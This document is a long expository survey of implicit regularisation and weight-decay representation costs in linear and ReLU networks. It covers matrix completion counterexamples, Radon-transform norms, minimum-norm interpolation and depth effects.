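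This let them refute the 2017 conjecture with a 4-by-4 symmetric matrix. The data fix six off-diagonal entries, with values 1 and 100. The minimum-nuclear-norm completion has rank two and a nuclear norm of 400, but gradient flow reaches a rank-one completion with a nuclear norm of 20,002.

Weight decay on a deep network would not readily favour this rank-one matrix either. The rank-two completion has singular values 202 and 198, so at four layers its penalty is about 28, while the rank-one completion's is about 141. By the Schatten formula, the rank-one completion has the smaller penalty only with fourteen or more layers. Both the penalty and unpenalised training can lead to low rank, but the trade-off between rank and size is very different in each.

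Li and colleagues also found that a two-layer network learns one rank at a time only if its initial weights are extremely small. With three or more layers, this behaviour depends much less on the initial scale, so it is more likely to occur at the scales people use.

### A problem in which every norm grows without limit

The failure of the nuclear norm left open whether some other norm or quasi-norm might describe unpenalised training. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, ruled out all of them with one small problem:

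$$M=\begin{pmatrix} ? & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the missing entry is m, every completion has determinant m·0 − 1·1 = −1 and therefore rank two. At m = 0 both singular values are 1, and every Schatten norm and quasi-norm is at its minimum. As m grows, the larger singular value grows and the smaller one shrinks towards zero, because their product stays at 1. The effective rank then falls towards 1, so lowering it means increasing m, while lowering the norm means moving m back towards 0.

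Gradient flow cannot change the sign of the determinant because, by the speed formula, a singular value in a network with two or more layers slows down as it approaches zero and never crosses it. If the product matrix starts with a positive determinant, the determinant therefore stays positive as the off-diagonal entries approach 1 and the bottom-right entry, b, approaches 0. This means m·b must be larger than the product of the off-diagonal entries, which is close to 1, so m has to grow roughly like 1/b. Once every observed entry is within 0.01 of its target, m is above 98. As the loss goes to zero, m goes to infinity, and so does every norm and quasi-norm of the matrix.

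The theorem holds for any depth of two or more layers. It covers only initialisations with a positive determinant, which common random schemes give with probability one half, however small the starting weights. It also assumes that the layers are balanced and that the loss converges to zero. Razin and Cohen proved this convergence for two layers started at a multiple of the identity, and observed it in experiments at other depths. m grows to infinity only if an observed entry is exactly zero. If that entry is 0.01 instead, m ends at a finite value of 100 or more, still far from the value that minimises the norm.

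The 4-by-4 example contradicts the 2017 conjecture. The 2-by-2 problem strictly does not, because the conjecture covers only cases where the solution converges, but it refutes the broader hope that each architecture has a norm or quasi-norm that gradient descent always minimises. Razin and Cohen suggest rank minimisation as a better description. Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, extends this description to tensor factorisations, which are equivalent to certain networks with polynomial nonlinearities. ReLU networks need yet another definition of rank.

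### What this means for weight decay

This is consistent with the Schatten formula, which describes the minimisers of a penalised loss. In the 2-by-2 problem, the completion with m = 0 fits exactly and has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 at every depth. The minimum of the regularised loss is therefore at most 2λ, so any minimiser has a penalty of at most 2 and a largest singular value of at most $2^{L/2}$, which is 2 for two layers and 4 for four. As λ shrinks to zero, the minimisers approach m = 0, the completion with the highest effective rank. In this problem, even very weak weight decay completely changes the best solution, though it may take a long time to reduce m once training has made it large.

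The result does not rule out norm-based explanations in particular settings. Gradient flow minimises the nuclear norm when the measurements commute, and in the experiments it came close to doing so when there were enough observations. Classification is a separate case because, under the usual losses, the weights can converge only in direction.

Ongie and Parhi prove that for ReLU networks with more than two layers and at least two inputs and outputs, the functions of cost at most 1 do not form a convex set. So even when weight decay is on and training finds the global minimum, the penalty on functions in these networks is not a norm. They present this as a mathematical justification for the "recent empirical observations" of Razin and Cohen that norms may not explain the bias of deep networks, but the connection does not hold. Razin and Cohen's main result is a theorem, and it rules out quasi-norms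 as well as norms, including the Schatten quasi-norm that weight decay induces. It also applies to two layers, where the cost of a linear network is the nuclear norm, which is convex. Non-convexity therefore cannot be the reason for the divergence, which comes from the path of unpenalised training and the determinant's fixed sign.

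## Two-layer ReLU networks: functions that bend little and vary in few directions

With ReLUs between the layers, a network no longer computes a single matrix, so singular values cannot describe the penalty. For two layers and one output, the representation cost of a function is the smallest value of $\sum_h|v_h|$ among networks that compute it with incoming weight vectors of length 1. For networks with a single input and unpenalised biases, Savarese and colleagues expressed this cost in terms of the function itself rather than the weights.

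### One input: the penalty measures total bending

With one input x, a hidden unit computes $v\,[ux+b]_+$, where u is 1 or −1 and b is the bias. Its graph is flat on one side of a kink and sloped on the other, and the slope rises by v as x passes the kink. In a whole network, the slope change at any point is the sum of the outgoing weights of the units whose kinks lie there. So $\sum_h|v_h|$ is at least the total of the absolute slope changes, which is the integral of |f''|. (Where f has a kink, the integral counts the size of the slope change.)

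The same weights determine the slopes far to the left and right of the data. A unit with u = 1 adds v to the slope on the far right, and a unit with u = −1 adds −v to the slope on the far left. The sum of the two far slopes is therefore a sum of the outgoing weights with some signs reversed, and its size cannot exceed $\sum_h|v_h|$ either. Savarese and colleagues proved that the larger of these two lower bounds is the exact cost:

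$$R(f)=\max\Big(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|f''(x)|\,dx,\;\;|f'(-\infty)+f'(\infty)|\Big).$$

The second term matters for functions that are steep but nearly straight. The line y = x does not bend, but its norm is 2 because a network needs two units to represent it, as $[x]_+-[-x]_+$. If the network has an unregularised linear term from input to output, the second term disappears and the norm measures only bending.

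A slope change of 1 adds 1 to this penalty, whether it happens at a single point or gradually. Classical smoothing splines, a kernel method, instead penalise the integral of f'' squared. The same slope change adds 10 to that penalty if spread evenly over a width of 0.1, and a sharp kink makes it infinite. Weight decay on two layers thus permits functions that are straight almost everywhere and turn sharply in a few places.

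For example, the training points (0,0), (1,2), (2,3) and (3,3) have slopes of 2, 1 and 0 between neighbours. Any exact fit must have a slope of at least 2 somewhere between the first two points and at most 0 somewhere between the last two, so its total bending is at least 2. Joining the points with straight lines achieves this minimum, with a slope change of 1 at x = 1 and another at x = 2. Two other fits also have total bending of 2. One has a single kink, rising with slope 2 until x = 1.5 and then staying at 3. The other follows a parabola between x = 1 and x = 2, with its slope falling steadily from 2 to 0, and is straight elsewhere. In all three cases the far slopes add up to 2, so the second term does not raise the cost.

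The three functions predict 2.5, 3 and 2.75 at x = 1.5. All exact fits with the smallest penalty agree outside the interval from 1 to 2, but they can differ inside it. Savarese and colleagues proved that for any one-input data set, joining the points with straight lines gives an exact fit with the smallest possible penalty, given suitable slopes beyond the first and last points. They also trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, using very weak weight decay. Both networks reached the smallest possible penalty, 4.35, but computed visibly different functions.

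### Penalising the biases selects one fit

Whether the penalty includes the biases may look like a technicality, but it settles the choice between these fits. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, calculated the cost for networks with penalised biases and a free linear term. The bias now counts as one of a unit's incoming weights, so their length is $\sqrt{u^2+b^2}$. The unit has its kink at x = −b/u and its slope change there has size |vu|, which gives

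$$|v|\sqrt{u^2+b^2}=|vu|\sqrt{1+x^2},\qquad R(f)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\sqrt{1+x^2}\;|f''(x)|\,dx .$$

The penalty on bending now grows with distance from x = 0. For the four points, the penalty is √2 + √5 ≈ 3.650 for the straight-line fit and 2√(1 + 1.5²) ≈ 3.606 for the single kink, which is now the only minimiser. In every fit with a total bending of 2, the average position of the bending is x = 1.5. Because the graph of $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ curves upwards, putting all the bending at that position gives a smaller penalty than spreading it out.

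The difference is only about 1 per cent, and it depends on where the data lie. If all four points move 10 units to the right, the difference falls below a thousandth of a per cent, because $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ is almost a straight line there. In theory the penalty still selects the fit with a single kink, but a training run that stops slightly short of the minimum could end at either fit.

Boursier and Flammarion proved that the exact fit with the smallest norm is unique for every one-input data set. It also has the fewest kinks of any exact fit if the data never contain six or more consecutive points where the lines joining them keep turning in the same direction. Data from a piecewise linear function can satisfy this condition, but data from a parabola may not. With 35 random points on a stretch that kept turning in the same direction, 17 kinks were enough for an exact fit, but the smallest-norm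 fit rarely had so few and seemed able to have almost 34. In binary classification, where the function only has to be at least 1 on one class and at most −1 on the other, the smallest-norm function that does so always has the fewest kinks, even without this condition.

Boursier and Flammarion also trained networks of 200 hidden units with weight decay. When the penalty included the biases, the trained function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. When the penalty left out the biases, the units' kinks were scattered, and part of the curve looked smooth. Starting from small weights gave few kinks in both cases, and they attribute this to implicit regularisation of the biases.

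### Several inputs: weights on creases

With two inputs, the graph of a unit is a flat sheet with a straight crease running across the whole input plane. With d inputs, the crease is a hyperplane, the set of points where $w\cdot x=b$ for some direction w of length 1 and some offset b (the bias with its sign reversed). An infinitely wide network assigns a weight α(w, b) to every possible crease, and its norm is the total of |α|. To find the norm of a function f, we have to work out these weights from f.

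Ongie and colleagues did this for networks with unpenalised biases and a free linear term. They start from the Laplacian Δf(x), the sum of the second derivatives of f along the d input axes. A unit bends only at its crease, so the Laplacian at x adds up the weights of all the creases that pass through x:

$$\Delta f(x)=\int \alpha(w,\,w\cdot x)\,dw .$$

Recovering the weights from these sums is closely related to a problem in medical imaging. A CT scanner measures how much a body absorbs along many straight lines, and a computer reconstructs the image from these totals. The mathematical tool is the Radon transform, which replaces a function by its integrals over all hyperplanes:

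$$\mathcal{R}f(w,b)=\int_{w\cdot x=b} f(x)\,ds(x).$$

For an odd number of inputs, and for functions that are smooth enough and fade away at large distances, the cost is then

$$R(f)=\frac{1}{2(2\pi)^{d-1}}\int\!\!\int\Big|\frac{\partial^{\,d+1}}{\partial b^{\,d+1}}\,\mathcal{R}f(w,b)\Big|\,db\,dw .$$

To compute this, one cuts the input space into slices perpendicular to w and integrates f over each slice. One then differentiates this integral d + 1 times with respect to the slice's position and adds up the absolute values over all positions and directions. With one input, each slice is a single point and the formula reduces to the integral of |f''|. Ongie and colleagues extend the definition to even numbers of inputs and to functions with kinks, for which these derivatives do not exist in the ordinary sense.

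### Few directions are cheap, round bumps are not

Suppose f varies in only one direction, so that f(x) = g(w·x) for some one-input function g and unit vector w. Then f and g require the same minimum weight norm, however many inputs f has. Feeding w·x into a network for g gives a network for f whose incoming weights have the same length. Conversely, restricting a network for f to the line along w gives a network for g whose incoming weights are at most as long. By the same argument, a function of d inputs that varies in only k directions, whether or not they align with the input axes, requires the same minimum norm as the corresponding function of k inputs. Bach used this property to argue that wide networks with an l1 penalty can adapt to low-dimensional structure hidden in the data.

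Functions that vary in every direction have larger norms. Consider the profile (1 − r²)² for r between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. A ridge with this profile, which varies along a single direction, has a norm of about 6.2 for any number of inputs d. A round bump with the same profile, where r is the distance from the centre, has a norm of about 46.3 when d = 3, by the formula of Ongie and colleagues. The bump's norm is infinite when d = 5, because the formula takes more derivatives as d grows and this bump is not smooth enough at its rim. For odd d of at least 3, a bump of the form (1 − r²)^k has a finite norm only if k is at least (d + 1)/2.

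For smoother bumps, with k two above this minimum, the norm grows only like d². Any function whose derivatives up to order d + 1 have finite integrals has a finite norm. Halving the radius of a bump without changing its height doubles its norm, so fitting each training point with its own narrow spike requires a large norm.

Sharp-edged functions can be out of reach altogether. With one input, the tent max(0, 1 − |x|) has slope changes of 1, 2 and 1, so it costs 4. The corresponding pyramid with two or more inputs,

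$$f(x)=\max\big(0,\;1-|x_1|-\dots-|x_d|\big),$$

has infinite cost, although a three-layer network computes it with finite weights. Two-layer networks can approximate the pyramid closely, but their penalty grows without limit as the error shrinks. The difficulty is that a unit's crease never ends, whereas the pyramid's creases stop at the corners of its base. Ongie and colleagues prove that the cost is infinite for almost every function that consists of flat pieces and is zero outside a bounded region.

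Training data come from a bounded region, so a norm defined over the whole input space may be stricter than necessary. *Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks* (Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh, 2021) defines a version that counts only the creases crossing a chosen region. This version is never larger than the original, and whenever it is finite, an infinitely wide network can compute the function on that region. With two inputs, the pyramid near its tip is 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|. Two units and a free linear term compute this with a norm of 4, so the pyramid's norm is large only on regions that reach the corners of its base. On a bounded ball, unlike on the whole space, different sets of crease weights can produce the same function.

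No kernel method has the same preference. Kernel norms obey the parallelogram law, $\|f+g\|^2+\|f-g\|^2=2\|f\|^2+2\|g\|^2$, but the network's norm does not. If two units each have norm 1 in the network's norm and have creases in different directions, their sum and difference both have norm 2, so the left side is 8 and the right side is 4. Ongie and colleagues use this argument to rule out every kernel, including the one obtained by fixing the hidden units at random.

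### Back to finite networks

Adding a free linear term slightly lowers the limit of N hidden units. In *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, Parhi and Nowak (2020) proved that with N training points and d inputs, some minimiser is a ReLU network with at most N − (d + 1) hidden units plus a linear function with a constant term. The linear function has d + 1 free coefficients, which accounts for the lower limit. In the example with four points and one input, the limit is two units, the same number that the straight-line fit uses.

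The earlier arguments for a limit of N units assumed that the possible units form a closed and bounded set. This assumption fails when biases are unpenalised, because a crease can lie arbitrarily far away, so it is not obvious that a best function exists. Parhi and Nowak proved that one does for strictly convex losses that grow without limit as the predictions do, provided that a linear function with a constant term is uniquely determined by its values at the training inputs.

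Pilanci and Ergen found a way to write training with weight decay as a convex problem of finite size. Each hidden unit is on for some of the N training inputs and off for the others. As its incoming weights vary, only finitely many on/off patterns can occur, and within one pattern the unit's outputs on the training set are linear in its weights. Let the rows of a matrix X hold the training inputs, and let $D_i$ be a diagonal matrix with ones for the inputs that are on in pattern i and zeros elsewhere. In a network without biases, a unit with this pattern contributes $D_iXuv$ to the predictions and |v|‖u‖ to the penalty. Writing $z_i$ for the product |v|u of a unit with positive v, and $z_i'$ for that of a unit with negative v, turns the problem into

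$$\min_{z,\,z'}\;\text{loss}\Big(\sum_i D_iX(z_i-z_i')\Big)+\lambda\sum_i\big(\|z_i\|+\|z_i'\|\big),$$

where every $z_i$ and $z_i'$ must itself produce pattern i. One vector per pattern and sign is enough, because adding two vectors with the same pattern gives a third with that pattern, whose length is at most the sum of theirs. Boursier and Flammarion cite a related theorem by Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, under which the cheapest exact fit has at most one unit per pattern and at most N + 1 units in total.

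Convexity removes the local minima, but the problem can still be hard to compute. It is small for N points with two inputs, which have at most 2N patterns, but 1,000 points with ten inputs can have about 5 × 10²¹ patterns.

### What the preference gains in prediction

A preference for cheap functions helps prediction when the function to be learned is itself cheap. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, measured the benefit for training labels that equal a function of finite cost plus Gaussian noise. They considered the network that minimises the squared training error plus weight decay, and asked how fast its mean squared distance from the true function falls as N grows. Up to logarithmic factors, this error shrinks at the rate

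$$N^{-\frac{d+3}{2d+3}} .$$

No method can do better in the worst case over such functions, apart from the logarithmic factors. *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU$^k$ neural networks* (2023) also confirms this by measuring how rich this set of functions is.

Linear methods do much worse. A method is linear if each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that do not depend on the labels. Kernel methods with a squared penalty are linear. Parhi and Nowak proved that the worst-case error of any linear method shrinks no faster than $N^{-3/(d+3)}$. The table shows how many times larger the training set must become to cut the error to a tenth, ignoring logarithmic factors.

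| Inputs | Exponent, weight decay | Exponent, linear methods | Growth needed, weight decay | Growth needed, linear methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 18 times | at least 22 times |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 59 times | at least 21,500 times |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 94 times | at least 2 × 10³⁴ times |

With one input, two-layer ReLU networks and linear methods perform nearly equally well. With many inputs, networks have an advantage on functions that change sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in the others. Training uses the labels to set where and in which directions a network's function bends, whereas a linear method fixes how strongly it smooths in each place and direction before the labels are used, so it can't adapt to the directions that matter.

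On a bounded region, K hidden units can approximate a function of finite cost with a maximum error of order $K^{-(d+3)/(2d)}$, where d is the number of inputs. The decay exponent $(d+3)/(2d)$ also stays above one half for every d.

These rates assume that the true function has a finite norm. This condition becomes more demanding as d grows, because a function that varies in all directions needs more derivatives to satisfy it. For functions with only a fixed order of smoothness α, below (d + 3)/2, *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU$^k$ neural networks* gives the best possible rate for any method as $N^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}$, and shows that least-squares fitting of two-layer networks attains it. With ten inputs and α = 2, which roughly means bounded second derivatives, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 3,200 times as many examples. The small numbers in the table therefore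 depend on the true function having a small norm. They also assume that training reaches the global minimum of the penalised loss.

### Exact fits to noisy labels

The rates above are for penalised fits, which leave some training error when the labels are noisy, but the width experiments of 2014 mostly ran to zero training loss. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, asked what happens when a network fits every noisy label exactly with the smallest possible l2 penalty, as it would in the limit of vanishing weight decay. Their networks have one input, penalised biases and an unpenalised linear term. The training inputs are random points between 0 and 1, and each label is the value of a true function plus noise.

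Overfitting is called tempered if the test error stays within a constant factor of the noise level as N grows, and catastrophic if the test error grows without limit. Joining the training points with straight lines gives tempered overfitting, because every prediction between two neighbouring points lies between their labels. The minimum-norm fit can go outside this range, because it uses one fewer kink by extending the lines on either side until they meet.

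Suppose four neighbouring points have the labels 0, 1, 1 and 0. The middle two are 1 apart, and each outer point is ℓ from its nearest neighbour. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives a fit that stays at 1 between the middle two. The minimum-norm fit extends the rising line from the left and the falling line from the right until they meet halfway, at a height of 1 + 1/(2ℓ). This peak is 1.5 when ℓ is 1 and 51 when ℓ is 0.01, although no label exceeds 1.

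How much these spikes matter depends on how often random inputs fall so close together. A very tall spike needs short gaps on both sides. The chance that both gaps are shorter than a small fraction t of the average gap is roughly t², so the chance of a spike taller than h is about 1/h². The average height is therefore finite, but the average squared height is infinite.

Joshi and colleagues proved that overfitting is tempered when the test error is measured by the absolute error, with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows. For the absolute error raised to a power p between 1 and 2, their bound is proportional to 1/(2 − p), so it grows without limit as p approaches 2. Overfitting becomes catastrophic at p = 2, the usual squared error, and remains so for larger p, even if the true function is zero everywhere and the noise is Gaussian.

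Even the absolute error is infinite when averaged over all possible training sets. Beyond the first and last training points, the fit continues in a straight line, and in rare training sets two points at one end are so close together that this line is extremely steep. With evenly spaced inputs, spikes can at most double the height of the fit, and overfitting is tempered for every p. The error therefore diverges only when the labels are noisy and the gaps between inputs are irregular.

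These findings make it less clear that having few kinks helps networks generalise. Boursier and Flammarion suspected that it does, though they also described the benefit as unclear. When a network fits noisy labels exactly, using fewer kinks produces the spikes. If the penalty leaves out the biases, the straight-line fit and the spiky one are both among the fits with the smallest penalty, so minimising it can lead to either a bounded squared error or one that diverges.

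Classification is less sensitive to spikes because only the sign of the output counts, so their height hardly matters. Joshi and colleagues cite independent work by Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, who found tempered overfitting for classification with the same kind of network. For regression, the remedy is to balance the training error against the norm instead of fitting the noise. Under mild assumptions, the learned function then converges to the true one as N grows, including in squared error.

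## Networks with three or more layers: from smoothness to low dimension

With two layers, weight decay favours functions that bend little. In linear networks, extra layers make the same penalty favour low-rank maps. Deep ReLU networks combine the two effects, but nobody has found an exact formula for their representation cost. Researchers have come closest for networks whose extra layers are all linear and come before a single ReLU layer.

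### Linear layers before one ReLU layer

Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2025), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*, study networks of the form

$$f(x)=a\cdot[W_{L-1}\cdots W_2W_1x+b]_+ +c .$$

The product of the matrices is a single matrix W, so these networks compute the same functions at every depth as a two-layer network does. Only the cost changes. By the Schatten formula for linear networks, the cheapest way to build W from L − 1 factors gives

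$$R_L(f)=\min\;\frac1L\|a\|^2+\frac{L-1}{L}\sum_i\sigma_i(W)^{2/(L-1)},$$

where the minimum runs over all two-layer networks that compute f. More linear layers therefore mean a stronger preference for a W of low rank. If W has rank r, the function varies in only r directions of the input space and stays constant in all the others.

The same preference can be expressed in terms of the function alone. Let $\sigma_1(f)\ge\sigma_2(f)\ge\dots$ be the root-mean-square slopes of f along a suitable set of perpendicular directions. (They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the average of $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$ over the inputs.) The number of non-zero slopes is the index rank r. Parkinson and colleagues proved that

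$$\sum_k\sigma_k(f)^{2/L}\;\le\;R_L(f)\;\le\;r^{\,1-2/L}\,R_2(f)^{2/L}.$$

As L grows, both sides tend to r, and the number of directions replaces the two-layer cost as the quantity that matters most.

One of their examples has two inputs and three training points. The origin has label 0. The other two points have label 1 and lie at distance 1 from the origin, one to the right and one to the left, each raised above the horizontal axis by a small angle, say 20°. The two-layer fit with the smallest penalty has one unit pointing at each of these two points. Its penalty is 2, and it varies in both directions. Another exact fit, $|x_1|/\cos 20°$, varies only horizontally and has a penalty of 2.13, so two-layer weight decay favours the first. At four layers, by the inequalities above, the first fit has a penalty of at least 1.52 and the second at most 1.46, so weight decay favours the second.

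Parkinson and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 20 inputs. The true functions varied in one, two or five directions, and the labels had no noise or one of three levels of noise. For each data set, they used held-out examples to choose the number of layers and the strength of weight decay, then compared the result with a two-layer network tuned in the same way. Networks with linear layers needed fewer examples to approach the lowest possible test error, both on inputs like those in training and on inputs from a cube twice as wide. Their smaller slopes were often many orders of magnitude below those of the two-layer networks, and their main directions of variation were closer to the true ones. When the labels had a little noise, the number of directions with a slope above 0.001 almost always matched the true number.

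Too many linear layers can make the penalty favour too few directions. In another example, 32 training points come from the function $[x_1]_+-[x_2]_+$, which varies in two directions and has a two-layer penalty of 2. A fit that varies in only one direction has to zigzag steeply, and the smallest two-layer penalty for such a fit is about 287.5. But with L layers, the penalty for that fit is at most $287.5^{2/L}$, which by 18 layers is below the penalty for the true function. Parkinson and colleagues never saw trained networks lose a direction in this way, but they used at most nine layers.

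The result has limited implications for ordinary networks. Two-layer networks already learn such data at the best possible rate, so adding linear layers can reduce the error only by a constant factor. When Parkinson and colleagues added ReLU layers instead, the trained networks neither concentrated their variation in a few directions nor generalised better, so fully nonlinear networks need a separate theory.

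### The cost of a fully nonlinear network

Ongie and Parhi study ReLU networks of any depth, with hidden layers as wide as necessary and unpenalised biases. They prove several properties of the cost but have no formula for it.

Let $R(f)$ be the smallest penalty with which a network of $L$ layers can represent a function $f$. Multiplying every weight by a positive number $c$, and adjusting the biases to match, multiplies the output by $c^L$ and the penalty by $c^2$. Making a function $\alpha$ times as large therefore multiplies $R(f)$ by $\alpha^{2/L}$. In a six-layer network, a function 1,000 times as large needs only 10 times the penalty. Two networks can also run side by side and add their outputs at the end, so $R(f+g)$ is at most $R(f) + R(g)$. Together, these properties make $R(f)^{L/2}$ a quasi-norm, except that it is zero for all constant functions.

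With more than two layers and at least two inputs and outputs, it is not a norm. The proof uses the Jacobian, the matrix of the slopes of every output with respect to every input. If its k largest singular values at some input are $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$, then

$$R(f)\;\ge\;k\,(\sigma_1\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_k)^{2/(kL)} .$$

This bound extends the earlier example of two diagonal matrices to ReLU networks. A chain of L weights equal to 1 computes $([x_1]_+,0)$, and another computes $(0,[x_2]_+)$, so each function has representation cost 1. Where both inputs are positive, the Jacobian of their average has two singular values of ½, so the average has at least as high a representation cost as in the linear case. Ongie and Parhi credit the first proof of non-convexity to an AI model, ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

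They also prove a deep version of the limit on hidden units. With N training examples, at least one best function is a finite network with at most N² units in each hidden layer. At any width of N² or more, a global minimum of ordinary penalised training gives a best function. Earlier theorems of this kind either changed the architecture or did not cover limits of ever wider networks, and whether a best function existed among those limits had been an open problem. The bound is very large, at 2.5 billion units per layer for 50,000 examples. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, which uses a similar bound of N(N + 1), notes that much smaller widths are often enough.

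*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures functions computed by deep networks with a norm that is not based on squared weights, and relates that norm to the weight-decay penalty. For ReLUs, the norm covers the same functions as an earlier definition by nested integrals.

An extra layer never makes a finite representation cost infinite, because it can pass its input on unchanged, as $t=[t]_+-[-t]_+$. A third layer makes the cost finite for some functions whose two-layer cost is infinite, including the pyramid with two or more inputs. Ongie and Parhi don't know whether a fourth or later layer does the same for other functions. Results on finite networks help little here, because with up to 11 inputs, three layers can compute every continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces, and nobody has found such a function with more inputs that needs a fourth layer.

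It is also unknown whether every function with bounded slopes has a finite cost at some depth, whether some ordinary norm agrees with the quasi-norm up to constant factors, and how the cost behaves for functions built from simple steps that each depend on few variables. For two layers, a function made of finitely many flat pieces has a finite cost only if a finite two-layer network computes it, but the corresponding statement for deeper networks is unproved.

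### What a third layer makes learnable

The pyramid does not show that three-layer networks learn better than two-layer ones, since a two-layer network might approximate it well enough at a moderate cost. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* therefore compares how many examples each kind needs. The function to learn takes two points x and x′ on the unit sphere in d dimensions and computes

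$$f(x,x')=\psi\big(\sqrt d\;x\cdot x'\big),$$

where ψ is a sawtooth with 3d teeth between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. In a three-layer network, the first hidden layer can approximate the product x·x′ and the second can compute the sawtooth. The cost of a good approximation then grows only like $d^{5/2}$.

The weight norm that a two-layer network needs to approximate f even roughly grows exponentially with d. This follows from Daniely's 2017 proof that two-layer networks need exponentially many units to approximate functions of this type. If a two-layer network with a small norm could approximate f, a random selection of its units would give a narrow network that computes nearly the same function, which Daniely's result rules out.

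A two-layer network can fit N random examples exactly at a cost of order $N^{(d+3)/(d-1)}$, which is not much more than N when d is large. Penalised training never selects a function with a higher cost than this fit, because no function has a lower training loss than an exact fit. Unless N is exponential in d, the selected function's cost is therefore too low for it to approximate f, and its mean squared error stays at 0.0001 or more on average for every λ. With three layers, about $d^{15}/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough to bring the error below ε.

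If two-layer networks can learn a function from polynomially many examples, so can three-layer networks, though the proof allows them to need roughly the sixth power of the number two-layer networks need.

These theorems separate polynomial from exponential growth but do not give realistic sample sizes. For d = 10, $d^{15}$ is 10¹⁵, though the same paper conjectures that fewer examples are enough. The sawtooth also becomes steeper as d grows, and it is unknown whether any family of functions with bounded slopes shows a similar gap. Finally, the theorems assume that training finds the best trade-off between the loss and the norm of the weights.

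### Very deep networks: the cost approaches a rank

In *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, Jacot (2022) studied how the representation cost behaves as the number of layers goes to infinity. In linear networks, it tends to the rank of the matrix. The rank of a nonlinear function f can be defined in more than one way, and two definitions matter here. The Jacobian rank is the largest rank that the Jacobian of f has at any input. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which f can be written as a continuous piecewise linear map from the inputs to k numbers, followed by another from those k numbers to the outputs.

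Jacot proved that the limit of the cost lies between the two:

$$\text{Jacobian rank}\;\le\;\lim_{L\to\infty}R_L(f)\;\le\;\text{bottleneck rank}.$$

The upper bound comes from constructing a network whose first few layers compute the k numbers and whose last few turn them into outputs. The layers in between only pass the k numbers on. If the numbers are positive, ReLUs leave them unchanged, so k weights of 1 per layer are enough and each of these layers adds k to the sum of squares. The penalty divides this sum by L, so in a very deep network the contribution of the first and last layers becomes negligible and the penalty approaches k. The lower bound holds because a ReLU network is linear around almost every input, and the penalty is at least the value the Schatten formula gives for that linear map.

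Suppose a function has 100 inputs and 20 outputs, and each output is a different function of the distance from the origin. Every output varies in all 100 input directions, so the index rank is 100, and linear layers before a single ReLU layer would gain nothing from the function's symmetry. Its bottleneck rank is 1, because the first few layers can compute the squared distance, the middle layers can carry this one number, and the last layers can compute the 20 outputs from it. (Strictly, the definition applies to a piecewise linear approximation of this function.) More generally, if rotations or other transformations of the input leave f unchanged, the middle layers need to carry only enough numbers to distinguish inputs that these transformations cannot turn into one another. The bottleneck rank can therefore be low even when f varies in every direction.

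The two ranks can differ. If the inputs lie on a circle and the function returns them unchanged, an input can move in only one direction at any point, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But any continuous map from the circle to a single number sends two different points to the same value, so the bottleneck rank is 2. Jacot conjectured that the representation cost always tends to the bottleneck rank, and proved this for functions that consist of a linear map between two invertible changes of coordinates. Ongie and Parhi extended the lower bound to limits of networks, but it is not known whether the upper bound also holds for these limits.

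*Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* tests the connection with symmetry by training a 25-layer network to predict how the loss of a small optimisation problem falls when gradient descent starts from a given vector. Rotating the vector around a certain axis hardly changes the answer, so two numbers are enough to predict it: the vector's position along the axis and its distance from it. With weight decay, the network learned a two-dimensional internal representation that was nearly the same for inputs that differ only by such a rotation.

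### Dimension against regularity

The limit leaves a great deal undecided. Any function with a single output has a bottleneck rank of at most 1, however wildly it oscillates, so the rank alone cannot choose between two such fits. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* adds a correction for finite depth. For a linear map, each term of the cost is $\sigma^{2/L}\approx 1+\frac{2}{L}\ln\sigma$, so the cost is roughly the rank plus 2/L times the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero singular values. For a nonlinear function whose cost tends to k, the corresponding approximation is

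$$R_L(f)\approx k+\frac{Q(f)}{L},\qquad Q(f)\ge 2\ln(\sigma_1\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_k),$$

where the σs are the singular values of the Jacobian at any input where its rank is k. Steep functions therefore have a large Q. If f applies one function after another and all three have the same k, then Q(f) is at most the sum of the Qs of the two steps.

Weight decay then balances low dimension against regularity. Each added dimension increases the penalty by 1 at any depth, but Q contributes less in deeper networks. Among functions with the same k, the one with the smallest Q still has the lowest penalty.

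With too many layers, this trade-off favours the wrong function. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set by mapping the inputs to distinct points on a line and then bending that line through all the outputs. Jacot proved that in a deep enough network, the global minimum is approximately such a function, whatever the true dimension of the data. Suppose the outputs fill a region of dimension $k^* > 1$. Neighbouring outputs are then about $N^{-1/k^*}$ apart, so a curve through all N of them has a length of about $N^{1-1/k^*}$. The function must therefore be steep, and its Q grows like $2(1-1/k^*)\ln N$. For $k^* = 2$ this is $\ln N$, so the rank-one fit has a smaller norm than the true function once L exceeds $\ln N$ by some constant. By this estimate, ten times as much data raises the critical depth by only 2.3 layers.

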